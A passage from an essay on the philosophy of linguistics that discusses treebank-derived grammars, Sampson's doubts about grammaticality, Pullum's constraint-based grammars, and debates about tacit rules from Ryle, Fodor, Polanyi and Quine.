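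Lita Taylor, Claire Grover and Ted Briscoe replied in 1989 with *The Syntactic Regularity of English Noun Phrases*, in which they tested a hand-written grammar on the same data. According to *Grammar without Grammaticality*, one objection that they and later critics raised is that several rules may together produce a single type in Sampson's sense. If a noun phrase needs three rules and writers use each one time in ten, the combination will appear about once in a thousand noun phrases, even though none of the rules is rare.

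The objection is strong, because a single rule can produce endlessly many types. Suppose a grammar allows an adjective before any noun, including a noun that already has one. Then "the apple", "the red apple" and "the big red apple" belong to three types, and each additional adjective makes another. The longer ones are rarer and no collection will contain them all, but one rule accounts for the whole series. "Fulton County, which receives none of this money" is likewise an ordinary name followed by an ordinary relative clause. So a count of types that keeps rising does not show that the list of rules is endless.

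Culy (1998), in *Statistical Distribution and the Grammatical/Ungrammatical Distinction*, argued that the 1989 reply was incorrect, but that Sampson's evidence had no bearing on whether grammatical strings differ from ungrammatical ones. Sampson predicted in response that any reasonable way of annotating the text would produce the same kind of smooth, gently falling line. He may be right, but a finite grammar whose rules can apply repeatedly could also produce a long tail, so the prediction does not refute the critics' point about rules.

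### Rules read off a treebank

We can try to count rules more directly with a treebank, a collection of real sentences whose grammatical structure people have marked by hand. Wherever an annotator has marked a noun phrase made up of "the" and a noun, we can write down the rule NounPhrase → the Noun. Doing this for every marked phrase in the treebank gives us a grammar that no linguist has written. In *Compacting the Penn Treebank Grammar* (1998), Krotov, Hepple and colleagues did this for the Penn Treebank and tracked how the list of rules grew as a computer worked through more than a million words.

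They hoped the list would approach a limit, which would have been evidence that a finite set of rules is enough for text of this kind, though perhaps not for poems or conversations. Instead it grew with the square root of the amount of text, so four times as much text gave twice as many rules. By the end there were 17,529. At that rate, a new rule was still turning up about every hundred words, or every five or six newspaper sentences.

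A rising curve is harder to interpret than a level one. It will rise forever if the list of rules is infinite, but it will also rise for a very long time if the list is finite and most of its rules are rare. No amount of text can therefore show that a curve will never level off. The researchers mentioned the possibility that natural languages have no finite rule set but put it aside. They also doubted that the true grammar was simply far larger than their list, because Eugene Charniak had reported in 1996 that a parser using rules taken directly from the treebank worked fairly well.

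They suspected the annotation instead. One of their rules was equivalent to NounPhrase → the Noun and the Noun, for phrases like "the child and the apple". This rule is unnecessary if the grammar already contains NounPhrase → NounPhrase and NounPhrase together with NounPhrase → the Noun. The annotators seem to have often left out the inner phrases when they were unsure of them, and each flat structure then produced its own rule. Later work by Vadas and Curran, *Parsing Noun Phrases in the Penn Treebank*, partly supports this. They show that the treebank marks noun phrases with different internal structures identically, and they added the missing structure by hand.

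Krotov and colleagues tested their suspicion by checking the rules one at a time and deleting each one whose effect the remaining rules could reproduce. Only 1,667 of the 17,529 rules remained. When they repeated the procedure in stages, adding a tenth of the treebank each time, the reduced list did level off. It was larger halfway through the treebank than at the end because some new rules made older ones unnecessary.

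Deleting rules in this way doesn't change which strings a grammar generates, so the long list and the short one accept the same strings, even though only the long one kept growing. Its growth therefore mainly reflects how the annotators drew their structures.

The levelling could mean that the rules of English form a closed list, or that the grammar has become so permissive that nothing new can fall outside it. The two-rule grammar that accepts every string, for example, will never need a third rule, however much text one reads. Krotov and colleagues measured how well their grammars analysed real sentences, which doesn't show how many bad strings those grammars would accept.

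The short list also did badly in the researchers' test, which used slightly smaller versions of both grammars. The full grammar recovered 71 per cent of the phrases that annotators had marked, and 78 per cent of the phrases it proposed were right. The short one recovered 31 per cent, and 19 per cent of its proposed phrases were right. The researchers concluded that many of the longer rules reflected real facts about English. When they kept the longer rules that the treebank's frequencies supported and dropped rules that had occurred only once, they could remove 58 per cent of the full list without significant loss of accuracy, which still left 6,417 rules.

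### What is in the gap?

The sentences that a written grammar misses may contain rare but correct constructions that nobody has yet described, mistakes, or new uses of the language that no grammarian could have foreseen. It may also be that no finite list of rules would cover the whole language.

Mistakes cannot be the main explanation for the failures, though they are common enough to matter. Foster, in *Real bad grammar*, collected 923 ungrammatical sentences from her own reading in about a year and a half, including "Want to saving money?" But in the test on the British National Corpus, ungrammatical strings and sequences of names and numbers together made up only 11 per cent of the failures. Gaps in the dictionary and missing constructions made up about four-fifths, and linguists know how to repair both.

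The constructions that Flickinger lists as new in 2018 give some idea of how many rules are still missing. One covers phrases such as "Summit hike, 20 km" and accounted for 65 of the 58,000 sentences. Another covers "the parent (subsuming) class" and accounted for 24, or about one sentence in 2,400. If every missing rule covered as many sentences as the second, and missing rules were the only problem, about 170 more would close the seven-point gap for the *Wall Street Journal*, which is fewer than the grammar already has. But grammarians tend to deal with common constructions first, so later rules will probably cover fewer and fewer sentences, and the number needed could be many times larger.

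Some of the missing material is ordinary. Sampson pointed out in 1993 that linguists had paid little attention to punctuation, dates, postal addresses and measurements such as "five foot ten". All of these are common in real text and have their own structure. In these areas, at least, neglect explains the gaps better than any deep fact about language does.

Separating rare constructions from new ones is much harder. *Grammar without Grammaticality* discusses a phrase from the American collection, "the Thank-Heaven-We're-not-Involved viewpoint, It Doesn't Affect Us!" The writer describes the viewpoint with a quotation and puts half of it after the noun. One could say that this follows a rule of English that writers seldom need, that it is a slip, or that the writer invented something readers happen to understand. The construction occurs once in the collection, and its frequency would be the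 same in all three cases, so a grammarian has to use judgment to decide whether the grammar should include it. Sampson came to think that such decisions have no right answer.

The data are even less able to show that no finite list exists, because any finite body of text has some finite grammar that fits it, if only a list of its sentences. Nor can they show that one does exist, because testing a grammar never finishes. According to Sampson, English speakers did not use "Whatever" as a complete reply in the 1960s, and he could then have offered it to students as an example of an ill-formed sentence. If usage changes in this way, a finite grammar could be correct for English in any given year, and researchers who kept collecting text would still keep finding things it missed.

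### From written rules to learned statistics

Engineers needed working parsers before these questions were settled. *Learning Unification-Based Natural Language Grammars*, a doctoral thesis, treats undergeneration as a practical obstacle for text-processing systems and uses machine learning to extend the grammar. Others built the whole grammar from a treebank. Charniak's 1996 parser used rules read directly off the Penn Treebank. Krotov and colleagues report that it recovered around 80 per cent of the marked phrases and that around 80 per cent of the phrases it proposed were right.

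A treebank also supplies frequencies, which help a parser choose among analyses. Suppose annotators marked 10,000 noun phrases, and 1,000 of them consist of a smaller noun phrase followed by a phrase such as "on the table". The parser gives the corresponding rule a probability of one in ten. It multiplies the probabilities of all the rules in each analysis and selects the analysis with the highest product. In "The child ate the apple on the table", it will attach "on the table" to the apple or to the eating, depending on which pattern the annotators marked more often. Hand-written grammars also came to rely on statistical ranking. The older annotation tool for the English Resource Grammar showed annotators only the 500 analyses that a trained statistical model ranked highest.

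Parsers of this kind seldom reject anything. Foster gave "Want to saving money?" to a later parser by Charniak, and it returned a sensible analysis. Its analysis of "The closure in computed breadth-first", where "in" is presumably a slip for "is", was poor. The parser flagged neither string as an error because it had no category of ungrammatical sentences. The English Resource Grammar is meant to reject such strings, but rejection is often less helpful when a program has to handle other people's emails. Foster recommends adding a second set of rules to describe the errors people actually make.

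The move to statistical methods, which neural language models later took much further, shows that marking up sentences and learning from them took less work than writing out the rules. That would be true even if a complete grammar of English were possible but would take two hundred years to write. A grammar read off a treebank is itself a finite list of explicit rules with numbers attached, so the success of parsers that use one doesn't show that explicit rules can't describe language. Engineers had stopped requiring a grammar to exclude every ungrammatical string, and a parser can be very useful without doing so.

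## Is there a definite set of correct sentences?

A grammar can fall short in two ways. It may lack some rules, which is a reason to keep working. Or the language may have no exact set of correct sentences, and then there may be no right answer about whether some strings are correct, however long grammarians work. Lists of hills can fall short in the same ways. If a list of all the hills in Scotland above 600 metres misses a few, more surveying will put that right. But surveying can't settle every dispute about a list of all the big hills, because nobody has fixed how high a big hill is.

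### Grammatical and acceptable

Linguists call a sentence grammatical if it conforms to the grammar of the language, and acceptable if it sounds good to speakers. A sentence can be either one without the other.

English lets a clause follow a noun to show which thing the speaker means, as in "the rat the cat bit". We can use this to expand "The rat died" into "The rat the cat bit died". Doing the same to "the cat" gives "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which most people can't follow without pencil and paper. Linguists usually count it as grammatical, because each step uses a construction that speakers accept. Speakers have no trouble with three clauses when each one comes at the end of the one before, as in "The dog chased the cat that bit the rat that died". To exclude the difficult sentence, a grammar would need to limit how many clauses can be unfinished at once, and such a limit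 looks more like a fact about memory than a rule of English.

The opposite case is "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated". It sounds passable, but "the maid" has no verb. The complete version is "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was cleaning every week was well decorated". Edward Gibson and James Thomas reported in 1999 that readers rated sentences with this sort of gap no worse than the complete ones. Yet readers who notice the missing verb will usually agree that the writer made a mistake. They seem to be judging the sentence by a standard that differs from their first impression.

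### Paths in open grassland

Geoffrey Sampson, who made the counts of noun phrases described in the last section, doubts that any such standard divides all strings into correct and incorrect ones. He argued this in a 2007 article, *Grammar without Grammaticality*, and later in a book of the same name with the linguist Anna Babarczy.

One of Sampson's examples comes from a novel by John Mortimer, whose narrator remarks, "as I have made it clear to you, I worry". Sampson would have left out "it". In a clause like "as you know", English omits the object of the verb because the rest of the sentence supplies it. But the full form of Mortimer's clause is "I have made it clear to you that I worry", where "it" and "that I worry" together form the object. Sampson looked for a more common construction that would determine whether a writer should omit both parts or only the second, and found none. He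 concluded that Mortimer's wording was good English and had been available to him all along. He compared himself to someone who always walks to work by one route and then learns that there is another.

Sampson pictures a language as open grassland crossed by paths, some wide and well beaten, others barely visible, with no fences. He suggests replacing the division between grammatical and ungrammatical strings with a division into strings that people already have a use for, strings that someone will one day find a use for, and strings that will never have one. In principle, researchers could find out which strings people already use, but Sampson thinks the result would be a long list of accidents, like a record of what a man ate each time he visited friends. Nobody can know which of the other strings will become useful, for the same reason that nobody can list next year's inventions.

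In the book, he and Babarczy argue that the idea of a fixed set comes from mistakenly thinking that grammar's job is to put a ready-made stock of thoughts into words. They consider this mistake more important than linguists' failure, in over half a century of trying, to draw the boundary of such a set for any language. In mathematical logic, rules determine exactly which strings of symbols are formulas. If English were a code for a fixed stock of logical thoughts, one might expect its sentences to form an equally definite set. But logic has one symbol for both "and" and "but", which English speakers don't treat as interchangeable. Languages also differ in which distinctions their grammar makes. In the Indonesian spoken in Riau, according to the linguist David Gil, the two words for "chicken" and "eat" can mean that the chicken is eating, that someone is eating the chicken, or "where the chicken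 is eating", among other things. Gil at first assumed that a speaker must have one of these meanings in mind, but later decided that this assumption was a habit he had brought from European languages.

This removes one reason to believe in a definite set but gives little reason to disbelieve in it. The legal moves of chess are definite, even though chess doesn't encode thoughts that existed before it. The long failure to draw the boundary doesn't settle the question either, because we would expect it equally if the boundary didn't exist or if English had many thousands of rules, most of which matter only rarely.

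### Rare sentences and wrong ones

Geoffrey Pullum replied to Sampson's 2007 article by writing a long sentence backwards and suggesting that, on Sampson's view, there was nothing odd about the result. *Grammar without Grammaticality*, which reprints Sampson's answer to his critics, compares this objection to asking why Australians don't fall off a round earth. The reversed sentence is odd, but Sampson can explain that by saying that nobody has yet found a use for it. Pullum's argument works only if being unused is different from being wrong.

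A point about probability in Pullum's *Theorizing about the Syntax of Human Language* (2020) supports that claim: some fully grammatical sentences will always be far less probable than some plainly ungrammatical ones. Every additional word makes a string less likely, so a correct sentence of eighty words may have almost no chance of ever occurring. People often produce short slips such as "The key to the cabinets are on the table", so a ranking by frequency alone would place the slip above the long sentence.

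Sampson accepts that good sentences can be rare, but he asks how a grammarian could tell a rare good sentence from a rare mistake if both turn up once in a million words. The obvious test is whether speakers would take the sentence back. Sampson himself heard a 51-year-old woman say that she never had to ask herself "Am what I doing is worthwhile?", and he cites this as an adult's mistake. But if a language has only more common and less common patterns, it is hard to say what was mistaken about her sentence. He could reply that she failed to say what she intended, but she presumably intended to follow some pattern, and her words did not fit it.

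To describe mistakes correctly, one must describe norms correctly, and Sampson doubts that it makes sense to call a description of norms correct. He objects that Pullum treats grammar like ethics, where Sampson thinks nothing is correct or incorrect. But one can describe the norms of a practice accurately without recommending them. Pullum points out that a rule of chess defines what counts as continuing to play chess but doesn't forbid anyone to stop. Likewise, a rule of Standard English defines what counts as using Standard English, and it remains the rule even if an actor or a comedian has good reason to break it.

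The smooth line in Sampson's noun-phrase counts doesn't settle whether a language excludes some strings of words. To show this, Culy invented two artificial grammars with probabilities attached to their rules, one that generated every possible string of its words and one that excluded some. Both produced lines roughly like Sampson's. Sampson replied that the line from the grammar with exclusions was less smooth than his own, though he was willing to assume that a cleverer artificial grammar could match it. He added that Chomsky had introduced the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical strings without argument, and that its defenders therefore have to supply the evidence.

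The most damaging reply concerns rules that appear to have no exceptions. In English, "the" comes before its noun. Sampson searched the hundred million words of the British National Corpus and found no case of it following its noun. He could imagine one, in which somebody explains that Norwegians say things like "bread the is on table the", but admitted that this felt almost like cheating. He therefore agreed to call violations of agreement and such basic word order ungrammatical. Kilgarriff, in *Grammar is to meaning as the law is to good behaviour*, thought most of Sampson's case strong but singled out these rules as the striking exception. Pullum held that Sampson had rejected his own thesis by making this concession.

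Sampson answered that the concession was small, because he mainly wanted to deny that there are fixed limits on how clauses and phrases fit together. In his view, rules like the one that pairs "I" with "am" could be strict while the larger structure of sentences stayed open. But the two are difficult to separate. To see that "are" is wrong in "The key to the cabinets are on the table", one has to know that "the key to the cabinets" is the subject and that "key" is its main word, although "cabinets" is closer to the verb. So a strict rule of agreement depends on how phrases fit together. In languages like Latin, where nouns, adjectives and verbs all have endings that must match, such rules apply to most of the words in a sentence.

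Meurers (2007), in *Some thoughts on Geoffrey Sampson's Grammar without Grammaticality*, argued for using many kinds of evidence besides collections of text. He also proposed replacing the picture of grassland with one of mountains, where some routes are popular, some are merely possible, and some are impossible. Sampson replied that he feels no law stopping him when he speaks. Students who hear that one can't say "Furiously sleep ideas green colourless" tend to answer that they have just said it. They have, but that doesn't make it grammatical, just as moving a bishop sideways doesn't make the move legal in chess. Both pictures probably fit parts of English, since Mortimer's "it" is unusual but possible, while "table the" is nearly impossible.

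### Asking speakers

Sampson distrusts speakers' judgments as another way to find the boundary if text can't show it. He cites the sociolinguist William Labov, who interviewed people in Philadelphia. They insisted that they had never come across sentences like "John is smoking a lot any more" and couldn't interpret them, but Labov then observed the same people using the construction. Linguists have been wrong too. In 1974 J. R. Ross claimed that an English verb with a prefix can't take a complement other than a noun phrase, and several linguists built theories to explain why. A few seconds of searching turned up the counterexamples "overindulge in food" and "reaffirm that it is illegal". The Philadelphia case is more serious, because people misjudged sentences of a type they used themselves, whereas Ross misjudged a generalisation, which is much harder to judge than a single sentence.

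Jon Sprouse, Carson Schütze and Diogo Almeida (2013) retested a random sample of judgments from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of theoretical linguistics, to find out how often published judgments are wrong. The journal's contributors usually rely on their own reactions and those of a few colleagues. The researchers drew 296 of about 1,743 English examples published between 2001 and 2010, in pairs where the linguist had claimed one sentence was better than the other. They recruited 936 people with no training in linguistics. Some chose the better sentence of each pair, some rated sentences on a seven-point scale, and some gave each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence. The results agreed with the published judgments about 95 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of between five and six percentage points.

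Linguists' judgments are therefore much more reliable than their critics had suggested, at least on contrasts of this kind. But the study tested whether one sentence is better than another, which is a weaker claim than that one of them is correct. Average ratings of three and five out of seven would confirm a published contrast without showing whether the boundary between correct and incorrect sentences lies between the two. Before the study appeared, Sampson had made a different objection, that people can agree because they share a misleading influence. When British schools taught Latin to everyone they could, many educated speakers sincerely believed that English had properties that only Latin has. Foster takes a middle position, that judgments can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones provided speakers judge naturally occurring sentences in context.

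People's ratings of sentences fall on a continuous scale, and some linguists infer that grammaticality is graded. A blog post, *degrees of grammaticality* (2015), answers that lead melts at 327.5 degrees Celsius even though we get a slightly different value each time we measure it. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman made a similar point with an experiment in 1983. Their participants rated 4 as a better example of an even number than 106, although a whole number is either even or odd. So graded ratings of sentences don't show that grammaticality itself is graded.

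The comparison with lead is less helpful for showing that grammaticality is all-or-nothing. Physicists have theories of melting and several independent ways to measure temperature, so they know the variation comes from the instruments. Linguists have much less to check their judgments against.

Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin (2017) looked at whether people rate sentences the way they rate members of a category with a sharp boundary. They used a program to translate English sentences into other languages and back, which spoiled them to varying degrees, and asked people online how natural the results were. These ratings spread out along the scale, whereas ratings of whether numbers were even gathered at the two ends. People can evidently give all-or-nothing ratings when they know a category is all-or-nothing. But speakers may not know the boundary of grammaticality as explicitly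 as they know what an even number is, and a translation program can damage a sentence's meaning along with its grammar. Lau and colleagues used results like these to explore whether a theory of grammar could be based on the probability of word strings. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2020), a reply, disputes that graded ratings of mistranslated sentences are the right test for such a theory.

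Speakers also differ from each other more than linguists used to assume. The linguist Ewa Dąbrowska has repeatedly compared native speakers with more and less schooling. In a study she published with James Street in 2010, adults matched spoken sentences to pictures. Graduates were almost always right. People who had left school early did very well on ordinary active sentences but made errors with passives, and more with sentences like "Every bowl has a fish in it". Brief training helped them a good deal, which suggests they had been unsure of the construction, not just inattentive. In earlier work on Polish, she asked adults to put invented nouns into the dative case. Some supplied the expected ending nearly every time, and others seldom did.

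These results make it risky to speak of what "the native speaker" knows, but they don't directly show that people disagree about which strings are English, because someone can misunderstand a sentence without judging it ungrammatical. A defender of definite sets can still say that each person has their own set. Sampson resists even this. Some people list the days of the week from Sunday and others from Monday, and he thinks it would be silly to say that they speak different languages. They have different habits, and each could adopt the other's tomorrow. If many differences in grammar are like this, a person's current habits don't mark the limits of their English.

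### Could a machine sort the sentences?

Speakers' ability to judge sentences has also served as an argument that a mechanical description of grammar must exist. In *Some Issues in the Theory of Grammar* (1961), the philosopher Hilary Putnam was impressed by how many strings people can classify at a glance. They need no information about who is speaking or why, and they can do it with nonsense they have never heard before, so they can't be relying on memory of the sentence. He concluded that a machine could very probably do the same. We can set out the argument like this:

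1. For any string of words, speakers can tell whether it is a grammatical sentence.
2. They need only the string itself.
3. If people can sort strings in this way, a machine that follows exact instructions can also do it.
4. Therefore some mechanical procedure separates the grammatical strings from the rest.

If the argument works, it rules out a possibility raised by Peters and Ritchie's theorem, that a computer could list the sentences of English but no program could determine, for every string, whether it was on the list.

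In *Are the Grammatical Sentences of a Language a Recursive Set?* (1979), the philosopher Robert Matthews attacked the argument's first premise. A set is recursive if a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given item belongs to it. Speakers fail on sentences like the one about the rat, the cat and the dog. When they succeed, they may be using rules of thumb that work for most of the strings they meet but aren't guaranteed to work for the others.

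Computer programs show how this could happen. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet a programmer can see immediately that a program printing "hello" once will stop and one printing it over and over will not. She can sort thousands of short programs correctly. Her success doesn't extend to all programs, and it doesn't show that a complete procedure exists.

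Putnam's defenders could reply that speakers fail only because of limited memory and attention, and that an idealised speaker would sort every string as grammatical or ungrammatical. But more memory would fix the failures only if speakers are already running a complete procedure. They may instead be using rules of thumb, which more memory would not turn into a complete procedure. To know that the idealised speaker succeeds, we would first have to know that there is a complete procedure, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

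The dispute also matters less than it may seem for sentences that anyone will ever use. English has a finite number of words at any time, so there are finitely many strings of up to a thousand words. If each of those strings is either grammatical or not, a table could record the answers, and looking up an answer is a mechanical procedure. The table would be far too big to build, but there is no limit on how long a mechanical description can be. This argument needs no premise about speakers' abilities. It assumes only that each string is either grammatical or not, which Putnam's first premise takes for granted and Sampson rejects.

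A second argument supports Putnam's conclusion for strings of any length. Known algorithms can determine whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string. If English has such a grammar, as Pullum thinks it almost certainly does, then a mechanical procedure can sort every string as a sentence or not, even if speakers can't. This argument depends on a claim about English rather than about its speakers but, like Putnam's, it assumes that the sentences of English form a definite set.

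### Grammars made of conditions

Pullum is nonetheless unhappy with treating a language as simply a set of strings. For more than two decades, at first with the philosopher Barbara Scholz, he has argued for what they call model-theoretic syntax. Instead of rewriting rules, this kind of grammar has a finite set of constraints like those described earlier, and a sentence is fully grammatical if it meets all of them.

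One condition for English is that every preposition phrase, such as "of his department", has a preposition as its head, or main word. Pullum writes it in logical notation along these lines:

∀x (PP(x) → ∃y (Head(x, y) ∧ P(y)))

This means that every preposition phrase in the structure has a head that is a preposition.

Because each condition applies separately, a string can meet some and break others. Consider these three:

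- A pronoun that is the subject of a clause with a present-tense verb takes the form "he", not "him".
- A present-tense verb agrees with its subject.
- A preposition comes before its noun phrase.

Adapting a series of examples from Pullum, we can check four strings against them:

| String | Subject form | Agreement | Preposition order |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is the chair of his department | met | met | met |
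| He are the chair of his department | met | broken | met |
| Him are the chair of his department | broken | broken | met |
| Him are the chair his department of | broken | broken | broken |

A grammar that only generates sentences will produce the first string but not the other three, and it does not distinguish among those three. The conditions show what is wrong and what is right with each of them. For example, even the last string has its subject before its verb.

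Conditions can also conflict. Suppose he and I have written a book together and I want to mention it with a possessive phrase. Pullum argues that in formal Standard English a phrase of several words marks possession with "'s" on its last word, as in "the king of Spain's book". But "'s" can't attach to a pronoun that has its own possessive form, and "I" has "my". Pullum goes through fourteen attempts, including "him and me's book" and "he and my book", and each breaks some condition. Many speakers prefer "his and my book", which he says breaks only one. English may have no fully correct way to use the construction here, so a speaker has to say "the book by him and me" instead. A generative grammar could also exclude all fourteen phrases, but it wouldn't explain why one sounds better than the others.

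Pullum also argues from invented words. English speakers recognise the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's made-up sentence "Pirots karulize elatically" as English. A generative grammar with a fixed dictionary can't produce it, but a grammar made of conditions allows it, because no condition mentions pirots. This is a good objection to the view that knowing English consists in knowing a particular set of strings, because people coin words every day. It is a weaker objection to generative grammars as such, since their writers could add a rule that allows any pronounceable new form to be a noun, verb or adverb.

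An obvious objection to Pullum's approach is that differences among bad sentences belong to performance, and that a grammar should describe only the good ones. Pullum replies that generative linguists don't keep to this restriction themselves. In a 1984 paper, Howard Lasnik and Mamoru Saito marked sentences with five levels of grammaticality and explained the levels by which principles each sentence violated. Pullum acknowledges, though, that their theory added conditions to a generative grammar, so linguists can describe degrees of badness without giving up generation altogether. Moot (2023), in *Do model-theoretic grammars have fundamental advantages over proof-theoretic grammars?*, questions whether Pullum's kind of grammar is fundamentally better.

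Counting broken conditions is also a crude measure. If we split the agreement condition into one for person and one for number, some strings would have two errors instead of one, even though English hadn't changed. To match speakers' ratings, a linguist would have to decide how much each condition matters, and the conditions alone don't determine that.

A model-theoretic grammar also draws a sharp boundary. Each condition is either true or false of a structure, so the sentences that meet every condition form a definite set, and Pullum says that anyone who wants that set can define it. This is why he can consistently hold that English almost certainly has a context-free grammar. Sentences outside the set can still fall short by different amounts. Mortimer's "as I have made it clear" raises a different problem. To apply the grammar to it, we need a condition on what "as" clauses omit, and Sampson's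 point was that we can't tell from English usage which of two conditions is right.

### If correctness is a matter of degree

If sentences are more or less correct, we can still ask the original question of whether speakers' ability guarantees that rules exist, and whether those rules would fit into a book. A rule-based account has to determine the right output for every case, but the output could be a score or a list of broken conditions instead of a yes or a no. For "He are the chair of his department", the right output might be "breaks agreement". Putnam's argument would need a stronger first premise, that speakers can place every string on the scale. Matthews's objection would apply to that premise too, since people can't grade a sentence they can't follow.

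Sampson's view, if true, is a more serious problem for a rule-based account. Suppose that before Mortimer wrote his sentence nothing determined whether his use of "it" was good English. Then no rules could have given the right output for that string, because there wasn't one. Knowing everything about English and its speakers wouldn't have helped. Adding a third output, "undetermined", would probably not solve the problem, because the rules would then have to separate the undetermined strings exactly from the good and bad ones, and it is hard to see why that boundary should be any sharper than the one between good and bad.

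A speaker's response to a string is a definite fact. Sampson paused at Mortimer's "it", thought about the phrase and accepted it, and this happened whether or not the phrase was correct. There could therefore be an exact description of what each speaker accepts, puzzles over and rejects, even if English has no definite set of correct sentences.

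## Do speakers follow rules they cannot state?

A complete record of which sentences a speaker accepts and rejects would not explain how the speaker judges them. Many philosophers and linguists have thought that part of the explanation is obvious. On their view, speakers get thousands of new sentences right, which can't be luck, so something must guide them, and whatever guides people to correct results is a rule. Since speakers can't state the rules of their language, they must know them tacitly.

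This is an argument for operative rules, the rules that speakers actually use. If it is sound, and the rules cover every sentence, then a rule-based account of grammar already exists in every speaker, and linguists would only have to discover it.

### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the general principle behind this argument, that intelligent action always needs a rule to guide it. His main objection goes as follows:

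1. Suppose that people act intelligently only if they first consider a rule for what they are about to do.
2. People can consider and apply a rule intelligently or stupidly, and the rule helps only if they do it intelligently.
3. So before they consider the rule, they must consider another rule about how to use it.
4. The other rule needs a further rule for the same reason, and so on without end.
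5. Nobody can complete an endless series of preparations, so nobody could ever act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so Ryle concluded that the supposition is false.

He supported the second step with the example of a bad chess player who memorises every maxim a good player can teach him but may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim suits the position. A further maxim about when to use the others won't help, since he has to apply that one too. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives a more everyday case. To follow instructions that call for a screwdriver, one has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If that knowledge also took the form of instructions, one would need to know how to follow those.

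The regress shows that some skills must work without instructions, but it doesn't show which ones. Ryle thought grammar was among them. He wrote that a good chess player plays according to the rules without thinking of them, and that people observe the rules of grammar in the same way. He called it a "shuffle" to reply that skilled people know the rules "implicitly", because someone could know them that way and still apply them foolishly.

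Ryle accepted that skills have principles, but held that theorists extract them from what skilled people already do, as Mrs Beeton's recipes describe how good cooks cook. He even claimed that it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. This comes close to inferring that an ability must have an account, and Ryle defended the claim only by saying it is a tautology that there is method in someone's cleverness. But an explanation of why someone tends to succeed can fall far short of a rule-based account. A cook may do well because she tastes the sauce and adjusts it, and that explanation doesn't determine how much salt goes into any particular sauce.

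### Fodor's little man

Jerry Fodor defended tacit rules in 1968 with a story about a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by following written instructions. The story seems easy for Ryle to attack, because the little man would himself need to know how to follow instructions. In a passage that Pasanek (2011) reproduces, Fodor answered that the little man was only a temporary stand-in for psychological mechanisms. He admitted that he knew of no correct theory of those mechanisms, but he thought the instructions explained how the person ties the shoes.

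Such instructions stop the regress by breaking a task into simpler steps, until each step is something the nervous system can do because of how it is built. Similarly, a computer program sorts names alphabetically by comparing two letters at a time, and the circuits make each comparison without further instructions. A circuit applies an instruction neither intelligently nor stupidly, so the second step of Ryle's argument doesn't hold for it.

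Fodor accepted the regress where he thought it applied. Pasanek quotes Fodor's remark that the little man has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking it fluently. If speaking Latin fluently required its own instructions, following those instructions well would require further instructions, and so on without end.

Stich and Nichols describe Fodor's paper as perhaps the earliest philosophical account of how to explain abilities by tacit theories. The paper makes a good case that people could be using rules they can't state, but it weakens the argument that they must be. Fodor's mechanisms get things right without rules, so correct performance doesn't by itself require them. Anyone who thinks speakers use rules has to show that grammatical judgment follows a program, as sorting names does, rather than working without one, as comparing letters does.

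Fodor also argued that speakers have tacit knowledge of their language, using what philosophers call the optimal simulation argument. Suppose that the best possible simulation of a speaker runs through a certain series of operations, and that a list of these operations would answer the question of how the speaker uses the language. Fodor held that the speaker then tacitly knows that answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* lists this argument among the reasons for crediting speakers with knowledge of their language.

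The argument depends heavily on what counts as the best simulation. The schoolgirl in the first section remembered her multiplication tables, but a machine that multiplies by repeated addition would give all the same answers. If that machine counts as the best simulation, the argument implies that she uses repeated addition, which she doesn't. To exclude the machine, we would have to require that a simulation also match her speed, her mistakes and the way she learned. That is reasonable, but then those facts are the evidence that she uses a particular method, rather than her ability to give the right answers.

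### Polanyi's cyclist

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi is the usual source for the idea of tacit knowledge. In 1966 he summed it up in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his best examples, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a given angle of tilt, physics determines how sharp the curve has to be:

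sharpness of curve ∝ 1 / speed²

A cyclist going twice as fast can balance the same lean with a curve a quarter as sharp. Cyclists roughly follow this rule, although hardly any of them have heard of it, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

Polanyi said that skilled people observe rules they don't know as such. This describes speakers very well, but it leaves open whether anyone could write down everything speakers know. He thought that knowledge could never become wholly explicit, because people need tacit skill to apply any explicit statement.

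The cyclist example also shows that finding a rule that matches a skill tells us little about how the skill works. The formula might describe a calculation in the rider's brain or, equally, the effect of a few reflexes that don't involve squaring speeds.

### Three grammars for ten sentences

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the American philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that *fits* a rule, meaning that the rule truly describes it, from behaviour that a rule *guides*. To guide behaviour, in Quine's sense, a rule must be among its causes, and the person must know the rule and be able to state it. Danish schoolchildren who learn English from a textbook are guided by its rules, whereas the speech of native speakers only fits them.

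Chomsky and his followers believed that rules guide native speakers even though the speakers can't state them. Quine found this puzzling because he thought a person must be able to state a rule to be guided by it. That requirement seems too strict, since a program guides a computer, in the sense of causing what it does, whether or not the computer can report the program. But Quine also asked what would make one grammar the speaker's own when different grammars fit the same speech equally well, and this difficulty remains even without the requirement.

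The small grammar that separated free verbs from strict ones illustrates the problem. It generated ten sentences, such as "the child ate" and "the apple devoured the child", and it used one list of nouns for both subjects and objects. Here is another grammar with a separate list for each:

1. Sentence → Subject VerbPhrase
2. Subject → the SubjectNoun
3. Object → the ObjectNoun
4. VerbPhrase → FreeVerb
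5. VerbPhrase → FreeVerb Object
6. VerbPhrase → StrictVerb Object
7. SubjectNoun → child | apple
8. ObjectNoun → child | apple
9. FreeVerb → ate
10. StrictVerb → devoured

This grammar generates the same ten sentences, and so does a plain list of them. If we ask a speaker about every possible string of these words, the answers will agree with all three grammars or with none. The grammar with one list of nouns is the neatest, which is convenient for the linguist but doesn't show that the speaker uses it.

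### Looking for matching causes

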